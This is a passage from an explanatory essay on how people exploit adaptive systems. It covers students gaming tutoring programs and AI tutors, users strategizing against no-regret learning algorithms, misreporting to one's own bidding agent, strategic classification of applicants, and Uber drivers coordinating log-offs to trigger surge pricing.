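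Simulated careless answering, which turned right answers into very fast wrong ones, lowered AUC by 15.2 per cent on average. Hint abuse lowered it by 1.83 per cent in the only data set where students could request hints. Systematic guessing made almost no difference. The 15.2 per cent figure probably overstates the effect in practice, since real guessers are sometimes right and gaming rarely makes up half of a program's records.

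The small figures describe predictions for students in the unaltered records, and a model can predict those well while being badly wrong about a particular gamer. Liu and colleagues warn that a program may credit hint abusers with skills they lack and then set them work that is too hard, but they did not measure this. The worked example shows that whether this happens depends on whether copied answers count as right. The models' only inputs were the student, the skill and whether the answer was right, so they lacked the response times that the detection rules rely on.

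### Is some of it sensible study?

A student who is stuck might click straight through to the last hint and study it as a worked example. Another may already know the topic and click quickly to reach something new. Both would be using their study time reasonably, and a program that punished the fast clicking would wrongly treat it as gaming, like a lender that treats paying off a debt as a trick.

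To study what students think while gaming, Zhang and colleagues asked ten university students to talk aloud as they solved chemistry problems with a tutoring program. They divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each, and coders judged that students were gaming in 39 of them. Students spoke more in the gaming clips, with an average of 105 words compared with 74 in the others. They were also more likely to read or restate information from the program, which they did in 46 per cent of gaming clips and 24 per cent of the others. They often went straight from a hint to an attempt, and they voiced a plan in 21 per cent of gaming clips, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

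The researchers conclude that gaming takes mental effort, but that students direct this effort at getting past the problem, and they support an earlier description of gaming as "self-regulated non-learning". The word counts are weak evidence of effort, because a student who reads hints aloud will say more without necessarily thinking more. The difference in planning is about 8 clips out of 39 against 21 out of 78, which is too small to rely on, although the paper reports it as highly significant. The movement from hint to attempt is more informative, but a student learning from a worked example might show the same pattern.

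Zhang and colleagues accept that gaming can be a reasonable response to a deadline or a badly designed program. It can serve the student's immediate goal, as the worked example also predicts, but that doesn't mean the student is studying. A researcher can't tell gaming from studying by speed alone, and would need to know what the student does after seeing the answer and whether they can solve the next problem without help. The lower test scores of frequent gamers suggest that most of what observers and detectors pick up is not efficient learning, though they don't rule it out for a minority.

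### Attempts to stop it

The simplest countermeasure is to make gaming slower. In the worked example, a ten-second wait before each of three hints would lengthen copying from half a minute to a minute per problem. Under the strict rule, copying would take 12 minutes, so the confident student would do better to work, but the struggling student would still save 18 minutes by copying. If the questions had four options, either student could avoid the wait by trying them all, which would take 12 seconds at three seconds per guess.

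Students do seem to look for ways around measures meant to stop them gaming tutoring programs. Vanacore and colleagues describe an experiment by Murray and VanLehn (2005) that combined a ten-second delay with advice to ask for hints only when necessary. Students requested fewer hints, but their overall performance did not change. LearnLab's *Baker – Closing the Loop*, a project description from a learning-science centre, adds that delays appear to have led students to new gaming strategies. Baker and colleagues had warned of such an "arms race" in 2004. Even when a teacher tells students to stop, according to Baker, they usually resume once the teacher walks away.

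The trial that Vanacore and colleagues analysed gives the best evidence on who gains when a program withholds help. It randomly assigned seventh-grade students to different algebra programs for nine half-hour sessions. One group of 402 could request hints and got immediate feedback. Another group of 385 could submit only one answer per problem and received hints and feedback at the end of each problem set, which ruled out both hint abuse and repeated guessing. The researchers estimated each student's propensity to game, α, with 0 as the average. The effect of delaying help on the final test, in standard deviations, was then

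τ(α) = −0.10 + 0.10α.

Delay therefore harmed the average student and helped only those with α above 1, about 5 per cent of the sample. Even for them the benefit is uncertain, because the analysis leaves a 10 per cent probability that the slope is not positive. A designer who imposes the delay on everybody harms most students because of how a few behave.

Other countermeasures respond only to students who game. Vanacore and colleagues also summarise a 2006 experiment by Baker and others, in which an animated dog on the screen looked pleased when students made an effort and upset when they gamed. Students also received extra work on the material they had skipped by gaming. Students with the dog gamed less and scored higher on a later test than students without it. The extra work takes back much of the time students save by copying, and the dog adds a small social penalty. LearnLab notes that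 such systems take a long time to build and are hard to use on a large scale. Two studies found that showing students graphs of their own behaviour also reduced gaming, but neither measured learning, and students could learn to make their graphs look good.

Making lessons more like games had mixed results in the algebra trial. *DragonBox*, in which students free a dragon by isolating its box in an equation, probably helped students however prone they were to gaming the system. A more abstract puzzle program probably left students who often gamed the system worse off than ordinary exercises with immediate hints would have.

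### Tutors that can hold a conversation

A general-purpose chatbot gives students something close to a bottom-out hint for any problem. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that language models gave to 203 students on a university course. More than 95 per cent of the replies explained the material or solved the problem outright. The level of help added little to predictions of later exam scores once the researchers accounted for students' earlier results and how they conversed. However, students chose their own requests, so this doesn't show what would happen if the replies revealed less.

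*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which was instructed to guide them without giving away answers. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved performance during practice by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used GPT Base did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had a chatbot. GPT Tutor's restrictions largely removed this harm.

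Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". Their experiment is stronger evidence of harm than the classroom correlations, because the researchers controlled which chatbot students could use. It also shows that practice results can be misleading, since a teacher who judged students by them would have thought that GPT Base was helping them learn.

However, withholding answers does not make students ask better questions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in some grades used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach them without giving answers. In the second year, the researchers matched 563 students' messages to their exercises. The median student wrote to Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which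 they made a mistake.

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, including "idk" and requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

Open requests for the answer therefore made up at most about one message in eight. That share may understate how many students wanted the answer, since those who had learned that Khanmigo wouldn't give it had little reason to keep asking. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrase, a student asks for the answer because they have already got the problem wrong and see no point in doing it again. If only the first attempt affects the score, asking for the answer is a best response. Another student asks whether the answer is 60, and Khanmigo confirms it. Students can still guess and check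 when a tutor withholds answers but confirms them, although the bare answers in the table may be replies to the tutor's questions.

The programme as a whole raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gain mainly to structured practice. Students could ignore Khanmigo without penalty, and mostly did. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically shortly after an exercise loaded, but students were no more likely to write to it. In a separate experiment with one class in the same district, the researchers varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

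## How much can a person gain by exploiting a system that learns?

A student who clicks through hints exploits a tutoring program with fixed rules, which stay the same however often the student does it. A program that learns from its results might be harder to exploit, because it can stop doing whatever turns out badly. But learning also follows rules, and a user who knows them can plan around them. How much the user gains depends on the learning algorithm. Against some popular algorithms, a user can get more than the Stackelberg value, which is the leader's payoff in a Stackelberg equilibrium and the most the user could get by committing to one strategy.

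Papers on this subject usually call the exploiter the "optimizer" and the system the "learner". The optimizer may be a person or a company, such as a seller whose customers use bidding programs.

### Regret and its variants

Suppose a user and a system play the same game for T rounds. In round t the user plays a_t, the system plays b_t, and the system's payoff is v(a_t, b_t). The system's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout:

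R = max_b Σ v(a_t, b) − Σ v(a_t, b_t),

where both sums run over all T rounds. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret, R/T, shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the user does.

One example is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights. It keeps a score S_t(b) for each action b, equal to the total payoff that b would have earned before round t, and plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ηS_t(b)). The step size η controls how strongly the scores affect its choices. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a well-chosen step size, the average regret over T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T).

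Exponential weights is a mean-based algorithm, which means that it mostly plays whichever action has done best so far. Formally, an algorithm is mean-based if, for some γ that tends to zero as T grows, it plays b with probability at most γ whenever another action b′ has S_t(b′) > S_t(b) + γT.

Ordinary regret is a fairly weak test, because it compares the system's play only with a single action. Swap regret also asks whether the system would have done better by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by playing Mid every time it played Right:

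R_swap = max_π Σ [v(a_t, π(b_t)) − v(a_t, b_t)],

where π is any rule that names a replacement for each action. A rule that replaces everything with the same action gives ordinary regret, so a no-swap-regret learner is always a no-regret learner, but the reverse is not true.

Both measures take the user's actions as given, so they don't account for how the user would have responded if the system had played differently. An exploiter can take advantage of this.

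### What an informed user can secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a user who knows both sides' payoffs can get about the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The user takes the best strategy to commit to, adjusts it slightly so that the system has only one best response, and plays it in every round. Any other response adds to the system's regret, so the system can deviate in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the system has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

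At the help desk in the first section, the user's Stackelberg value was 3.5, which the user approached by being honest slightly more than half the time. If the program uses exponential weights over 10,000 requests, with two actions and payoffs of at most 3, its average regret is at most about 0.05. When the user is honest 51 per cent of the time, discounting a request lowers the program's payoff by only 0.02, so the bound would allow it to discount every request. When the user is honest 75 per cent of the time, discounting a request lowers the program's payoff by 0.5. The program can then discount at most a tenth of the requests, and the user averages at least 3.05. Even over a million requests, the bound would still allow the program to discount a quarter of them at 51 per cent honesty. The user is therefore guaranteed close to 3.5 only in the long run, and in a shorter game does better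 to be honest more than half the time by a wider margin.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, against a no-swap-regret learner, the user can never get more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from a vanishing amount. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the system's action. If the system played Right in some rounds, for example, Right must have been nearly a best response to the user's average behaviour in those rounds, or the system could have gained by swapping it for another action. The Stackelberg value is the most the user can get by playing any mixture of actions when the system plays a best response to it, so the user's average payoff in each group of rounds, and therefore overall, is at most about that value.

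The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, such as the help-desk program. In hindsight, the program could have replaced every "trust" with "discount", replaced every "discount" with "trust", or exchanged the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two one-way replacements, so a program with no ordinary regret also has no swap regret. The user's long-run maximum is therefore 3.5, whatever strategy they use. The limit also holds in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

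### Top for half the game, then Bottom

With three actions, a mean-based learner can do worse. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which ε is a small positive number and each cell gives the user's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The user gains only when the user plays Bottom and the system plays Right. If the user commits to Bottom more than half the time, the system's best response is Mid and the user loses 2. If the user plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the user more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

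Let ε be 0.1 and let the game last 1,000 rounds. For simplicity, suppose the learner plays Left in the first round and then always plays the action with the highest score. (A true no-regret learner has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict every choice could make each one turn out badly.) The user plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500.

| After round | Score of Left | Score of Mid | Score of Right | User's total payoff |
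|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In the first half, Left earns 0.1 per round and the learner plays it. When the user switches to Bottom, Left starts losing 1 per round, and its lead is gone after 50 rounds. The learner then switches to Right, and the user earns 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds. Mid has been the best response since round 501, but its total score includes 500 earlier losses and catches up with Right's only when the game ends. The user averages 0.9 per round, or 1 − ε in general.

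The learner's total payoff is 0, and no single action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have gained 1 each time it played Right by playing Mid instead. Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner avoids being exploited this way because it in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. Once it switches to Right, Mid does better in every round of the new record, so the learner soon moves to Mid and the user starts losing 2 per round.

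A user gains less from a learner that adjusts gradually. Against exponential weights with a step size of 0.05, the same plan earns an average of about 0.59 per round over 1,000 rounds, mainly because the learner is slow to settle on Left. Over 10,000 rounds, the average rises to about 0.87.

The user also has to know roughly how long the game will last, because in round 1,001 Mid would take the lead and the user would start losing. Returning to Top wouldn't help, because Left would need 4,500 rounds to recover, and the user would lose 2 in each of them.

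### Finding the best plan

The three-column game is small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, Deng and colleagues treat the learner's scores as a position on a map. In each region, a different action has the highest score, and the user's choices move the position. The best plan is the most profitable route, but they left computing it as an open problem.

Finding the best plan against a learning system is computationally hard in general. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come close to the best plan against a learner that uses exponential weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend this to a wide class of mean-based learners in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. The shortfall is a fixed amount per round, even though the user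 knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. These results offer a real system only weak protection, because they concern the hardest cases among large games and a user may need only a profitable plan rather than the best one.

In a zero-sum game, where each side's gain is the other's loss, the same paper shows that planning is easy but brings the user little. The user can play a best response to the learner's current mixture in each round. *No Coin Left Behind*, the other 2026 paper by the same two researchers, studies how much the user can gain beyond the value of such a game. While the learner is still finding out which of its actions are bad, the user profits from its mistakes, and this gain is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learner's step size. Where no action is bad, as in rock-paper-scissors, the user can alternate between actions to keep the learner slightly behind,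 and this gain grows with ηT over T rounds. A small step size limits the second gain but increases the first. The learner does best with η near 1/√T, which keeps the user's total gain to the order of √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 times a constant that depends on the game, or about a hundredth of that constant per round.

### What the user has to know

All these results assume that the user knows the system's payoffs. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) ask how long a user who knows only their own payoffs needs to find the Stackelberg strategy. The user can try a strategy and see how the system responds, but a mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so the user may have to repeat a new strategy until it outweighs all the earlier rounds. If each test had to last as long as all the earlier rounds together, 20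 tests after a single initial round would take more than a million rounds.

Brown and colleagues construct games in which an uninformed user needs exponentially more time to learn how to lead a mean-based learner as the number of the user's actions grows. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the time needed in these games grows only polynomially. Learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of the game, as some versions of gradient descent do, also respond quickly to new behaviour. The long memory of a mean-based learner therefore helps an informed user exploit it but makes it harder for an uninformed user to lead.

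A copy of the system could shorten the search. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for many games an accurate simulator reduces the number of interactions needed from exponential to polynomial, even counting rounds played against the simulator. This suggests that a program anyone can download and test is easier to exploit than one that people can try only in real interactions. But the user has to be able to trust the simulator, because in general no strategy can guarantee the user both nearly the Stackelberg value when predictions about the system are good and no regret when they are bad.

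A user who knows only that the system is some no-regret learner may be unable to steer it. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that differ only in the system's payoffs. For any method the user might choose, some no-regret learner keeps the user below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. The user cannot reliably find out which game they are in. The learner in this proof is designed to defeat the user's particular method, so the theorem rules out a method that works against every no-regret learner but doesn't show that ordinary systems are hard to steer.

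Knowing how a system updates can be enough to exploit it. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar solve one case in which a learner with two actions always shifts towards the better response to the user's last move. At the help desk, the user could try an honesty rate, see whether the program becomes more or less trusting, and halve the range in which the threshold could lie. Seven tests would locate it to within one percentage point. In another case they solve, the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradual update rules, and the user knows its settings. The user plays each action in turn and works out the system's payoffs from how its mixture of actions changes. In both cases the user then commits to a slightly cautious version of the Stackelberg strategy.

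### Several learners at once

A user who faces several learners may be unable to secure even the Stackelberg value. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example with two programs. One chooses Top or Bottom, and the other chooses Left or Right. Each program earns 1 if they play Top-Left or Bottom-Right, and 0 otherwise. The user has only one action, and gets 1 from Top-Right, −1 from Bottom-Left, and 0 otherwise. The user averages 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the programs. But two no-regret programs can also cycle through Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left, which gives the user an average of −1/3.

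The programs never communicate, but each responds to the same history, so their choices become correlated in a way that no Nash equilibrium allows. D'Andrea proves that the user can still secure a lower value, which is the best payoff the user can guarantee by committing to one strategy when the learners may then settle on any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no learner would gain by swapping one of its actions for another. The proof requires learners that have no regret about such swaps.

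A group of learners is also harder to protect from exploitation than a single learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing programs face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every program has no swap regret, the owner may still gain by changing strategy over time. The paper constructs a set of algorithms that need no shared source of randomness. If all the sellers use them, the owner can do no better in the long run than by playing one fixed strategy. However, the programs have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that any method combining this protection with no regret would have to solve an equally hard problem, so there is probably no fast method that works for all games.

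### Learners that resist exploitation

In an ordinary one-stage game, a designer can prevent a single user from exploiting the system by choosing a no-swap-regret algorithm, and a standard method converts any no-regret algorithm into one. Games with private information or several stages need a stronger measure, profile swap regret, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) define in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. In the broad class of games they study, a user can manipulate a learner if and only if the learner doesn't keep this measure low.

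Auctions have a simpler solution, which is needed in practice. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, describes earlier work showing that an auctioneer who keeps changing the auction's rules can take all the value from a bidder that uses a mean-based algorithm. Zhao also cites evidence that advertisers on Bing bid much like no-regret learners. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls a bidding algorithm strategically robust if, in the long run, the seller's average revenue can't exceed that of the best one-off sale.

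Zhao achieves this by changing what the bidder learns. Suppose the only possible bids are 0, ½ and 1. Zhao's program learns what share of cases should get each bid, for example 50, 30 and 20 per cent, rather than learning a separate bid for each possible value of an item. It always gives the higher bids to the more valuable items. After each auction, it works out how a small change in each share would have affected its payoff and passes this to any no-regret algorithm. If all the bidders do this, the auctioneer can't beat the best one-off auction on average, even by changing the format every round. The method works with exponential weights, which the auctioneer could otherwise exploit. It requires that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and that a bidder can always avoid paying by bidding zero.

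This kind of robustness limits the user to the Stackelberg value but does not ensure that the system does well. Even a no-swap-regret program earns only about 2 against a user who leads at the help desk. Brown and colleagues find that when two no-swap-regret learners face each other, at least one would gain by giving up learning and playing its Stackelberg strategy in almost every game where no pair of unmixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

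The protection can also take time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the user's Stackelberg value is 0, but when the learner plays Left against Top, the user gets 1 and the learner gives up only ε. If ε is 0.01 and the learner's average regret is still 0.005, the user can get as much as 0.5 per round.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

The learning system may also act for the user. An advertiser, for example, tells a bidding program what a click is worth, and the program competes against other advertisers' programs. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) shows that the advertiser may do better by giving the program a false figure. The program then optimises for the wrong goal, but its bids also change what the other programs learn.

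The user's payoffs in their first example are the same as in the help-desk example, so the help desk can illustrate it. Suppose a no-regret agent now files the user's requests, and the help-desk program is also a no-regret learner. If the user reports their payoffs truthfully, the two programs settle on the Nash equilibrium, and the user gets 2.

Now suppose the user tells the agent that an honest request that gets discounted is worth 5, when it is really worth 1. Exaggerating is no longer always better by the agent's figures. Averaged over time, the agent is honest in half of its requests and the program trusts three quarters of the requests. At that rate of trust, honesty and exaggeration have equal payoffs by the agent's figures, since 3 × ¾ + 5 × ¼ = 4 × ¾ + 2 × ¼. The user's true payoff averages 2.5 from honesty and 3.5 from exaggeration, or 3 overall. A larger lie makes the program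 trust more often and moves the user's average towards 3.5, the Stackelberg value.

The false report works like a binding commitment. The agent stays honest half the time because its instructions make honesty look worthwhile, even when exaggerating would bring its user more. Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that if a player has an action that is best whatever the others do, but would get more by leading, that player gains by misreporting to their own agent, provided the range of possible reports is wide enough. The other side may misreport too. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, both users then end up better off than if both had told the truth.

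Misreporting can also leave everyone worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs ½ to make.

| Costs the firms report | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost, ½ | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| One reports 3/8, the other ½ | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
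| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce too much, which would lower its profit if nothing else changed. But the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises by an eighth. When both firms understate their costs, each earns 28 per cent less in equilibrium than with honest reports, and customers pay 0.60 instead of about 0.67.

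Bidding through learning agents can reverse which auction rules encourage honesty. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, they have reason to bid less than that. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that people who bid through no-regret agents gained by misreporting their values to their agents in the second-price auction, but preferred to report them truthfully in the first-price one.

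## Who leads when users and the system both adapt?

The exploiters in the last section made a plan and waited for the system to learn the behaviour the plan relied on. By contrast, when a bank publishes its rule for granting loans, the bank commits first and applicants then decide how to look good under the rule. Strategic classification is the study of situations like this, in which people can spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision.

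*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier. Contestant, who knows the classifier, can then pay to change the features it uses. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, while Contestant wants to be accepted without paying too much. In the opening example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home. This number predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

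### Where to put the cutoff

Suppose a bank's applicants have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those above 60 will repay. A loan is worth 20 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 2, for instance in fees for credit cards they don't need, so an applicant will buy up to 10 points to reach the cutoff. If the bank sets the cutoff at 60, everyone between 50 and 60 buys enough points to qualify, and the bank misjudges 10 per cent of applicants. If it sets the cutoff at 70, only people who started above 60 will reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes. The bank should therefore raise its cutoff by the number of points that would cost an applicant as much as the loan is worth.

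This accuracy burdens some good customers. A quarter of the people who would repay start between 60 and 70, and they now spend an average of 10 each to prove that they would repay.

The same approach works with many features if costs are "separable", which roughly means that each profile can be given a number and moving to a profile with a higher number costs the difference. Two profiles with the same number are then equally costly for any given person to reach, so the bank may as well rank profiles by that number and look for the best cutoff. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a rule even close to the best one is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve.

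The bank also has to know how much it costs applicants to raise their scores. If each point really costs 4, applicants add at most 5 points, and a cutoff of 70 shuts out everyone between 60 and 65. If each point costs 1, everyone between 50 and 60 gets in again. A method can still work when its cost estimates are slightly wrong. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. Costs can also be estimated in the field. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in Kenya in which researchers gave 1,557 people an app that imitated digital lenders and based cash payments on each person's phone use.

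Applicants can also be wrong about the rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports user studies that support the idea that people misjudge how much each feature counts. They may then put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can help or hurt the firm. Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable remedy, because outsiders can often work it out from the firm's decisions.

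### Faking and improving

Hardt and colleagues judge Jury by applicants' original features, so their model leaves out applicants who really become safer borrowers, for example by paying off a debt instead of hiding it. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) adds a third kind of change to improving and gaming, called wasted effort, in which someone makes an effort to win an acceptance they already deserved. The people between 60 and 70 wasted effort this way when they bought points to reach the higher cutoff.

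A bank would like people to improve, but faking improvement is often easier. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites an earlier result that a classifier can encourage improvement only if some way of improving gives people more benefit for their effort than every way of gaming. The paper finds that a series of levels that people can move up or down can encourage improvement in the long run even when this condition fails.

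### The slower side leads

These models mostly assume that applicants respond to a new rule immediately. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides learn over time and argue that the side that updates more slowly leads.

Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past the current version, so the filter leads. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the clicks they get that week depend almost entirely on the retrained filter. Spammers then do best to choose emails that will cause the filter to retrain in the way that favours them most, so the spammers lead.

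Let θ be the system's rule and μ the users' collective behaviour. The system's loss is L(μ, θ) and the users' loss is R(μ, θ), where a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed. The users' best response to the system's rule is μ*(θ), and the system's best response to the users' behaviour is θ*(μ). In the Stackelberg equilibrium where the system leads, it chooses θ to minimise L(μ*(θ), θ). In the one where users lead, they choose μ to minimise R(μ, θ*(μ)).

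In each period, the slower side updates once and the faster side then updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster side has almost reached its best response before the slower side moves again.

A slow system can find its best rule by experiment. It tries a slightly altered rule, waits for users to settle, and uses the resulting loss to decide how to adjust the rule next. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if L(μ*(θ), θ) is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of θ and users have time to settle, the system's average loss over T periods exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). A fast system only needs to keep fitting its rule to the latest data. Both sides' average losses then approach those of the equilibrium in which users lead.

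The second result relies on the strong assumption that users do about as well as the best fixed behaviour would have done once the system had reacted to it. Ordinary regret, as defined in the last section, instead takes the other side's actions as given. The theorem shows where users end up if they learn to anticipate the system, but it doesn't show that they will learn to. In a laboratory test by Chasnov and colleagues, however, people did come to lead a fast-adapting machine.

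### Why both sides may want users to lead

Zrnic and colleagues find that a system can do better by following. A linear model with one feature shows why. Suppose that a person's outcome equals their feature x on average, and that x has mean 0 and variance 1. The system predicts θx. Users want high predictions, and they can all raise x by any amount m up to 2 without changing the outcome. This raises their predictions by θm. Apart from unavoidable noise, the system's loss is

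½[(1 − θ)² + θ²m²],

and its best response to m is θ = 1/(1 + m²).

| | Users' shift, m | Weight on the feature, θ | Users' gain | System's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System leads** | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Users lead** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the system leads, it must expect users to make the full shift of 2, because once the weight is fixed, they gain more the further they shift. It therefore gives the feature little weight. If users lead, they know that a larger shift will lower the weight. Their gain from a shift of m is m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1, so they shift by only 1 and the feature remains useful to both sides. The example relies on the model having no constant term. With one, the system could subtract everyone's shift, and users would gain nothing whichever side led.

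The result for logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, doesn't have this weakness. In this version, only people with a negative label, such as borrowers who won't repay, change their features, so a constant can't cancel the change. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side's loss is higher when users lead than when the system leads, whatever the original distribution of features. For any fixed rule, the change that helps these users most also hurts the system most. A system that leads must prepare for this worst case, while one that follows can fit its rule to what users have done.

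Whether it matters who leads depends on how much users can change. In simulations where the two groups' average scores were 4 apart and users could move by 2, both sides did better with users leading when 10 or 50 per cent of people had positive labels. At 90 per cent, or when users could move by only 1, the equilibrium was the same whichever side led.

If both sides prefer to lead, each may try to update more slowly than the other, and Zrnic and colleagues note that this might prevent the two sides from interacting at all. Their model also treats users as a population that acts as one, but real users have to organise themselves to do that.

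### Drivers who log off together

Uber drivers have managed to lead the company's software, which raises fares when drivers are scarce, a practice Uber calls surge pricing. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) used interviews and forum data to study how drivers regain autonomy from this kind of management, and found that they guess at how the system works, resist it, switch and game it. Warwick Business School's summary of the team's research describes interviews in New York and London and 1,012 forum posts, some containing plans for mass log-offs. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week.

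Zrnic and colleagues give an example of users leading, in which drivers create a shortage, the algorithm responds by raising fares, and the drivers return to collect the higher fares. The posts are good evidence that drivers planned this, but they don't show how often it worked.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analyse when drivers have reason to log off to raise fares. In their simplest model, two drivers compete for an average of D passengers, where D is between 1 and 2. If one driver logs off, the other is sure of a passenger at a somewhat higher fare, while the driver who logged off gets a passenger only with probability D − 1. If both log off, the fare reaches its maximum, and they share the passengers when they return. The table shows one driver's expected earnings under this model, using an invented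 basic fare of $10 and assuming that higher fares don't put passengers off.

| Passengers (D) and maximum surge | Both stay on | Stays on, other logs off | Logs off, other stays on | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and $5 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.2 and $10 | $6.00 | $11.67 | $2.33 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 and $10 | $9.00 | $14.44 | $11.56 | $18.00 |

With few passengers and a small surge, the drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma. They would both earn more if both logged off, but each earns more by staying on, whatever the other does. With the larger surge, logging off pays only if the other driver does it too. With more passengers, it pays whatever the other driver does. The forum messages fit the second case best, since a call to log off is most useful when people are willing to join in but unsure whether others will.

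A lower cap on the surge removes the incentive in this example. But Schröder and colleagues find that a cap can backfire when demand is sensitive to price, because a smaller surge drives fewer passengers away.

Schröder and colleagues also collected about 28 million fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas in 2019. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, where news reports had described drivers logging off together, evening fares jumped repeatedly without matching changes in the number of seats on arriving planes. Fares in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai followed similar patterns. They could not see which drivers were online, so some of these surges may reflect real shortages. Uber limited the maximum surge after the reports from Washington, which suggests that it did not want drivers to lead.

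### Lenders and borrowers as populations

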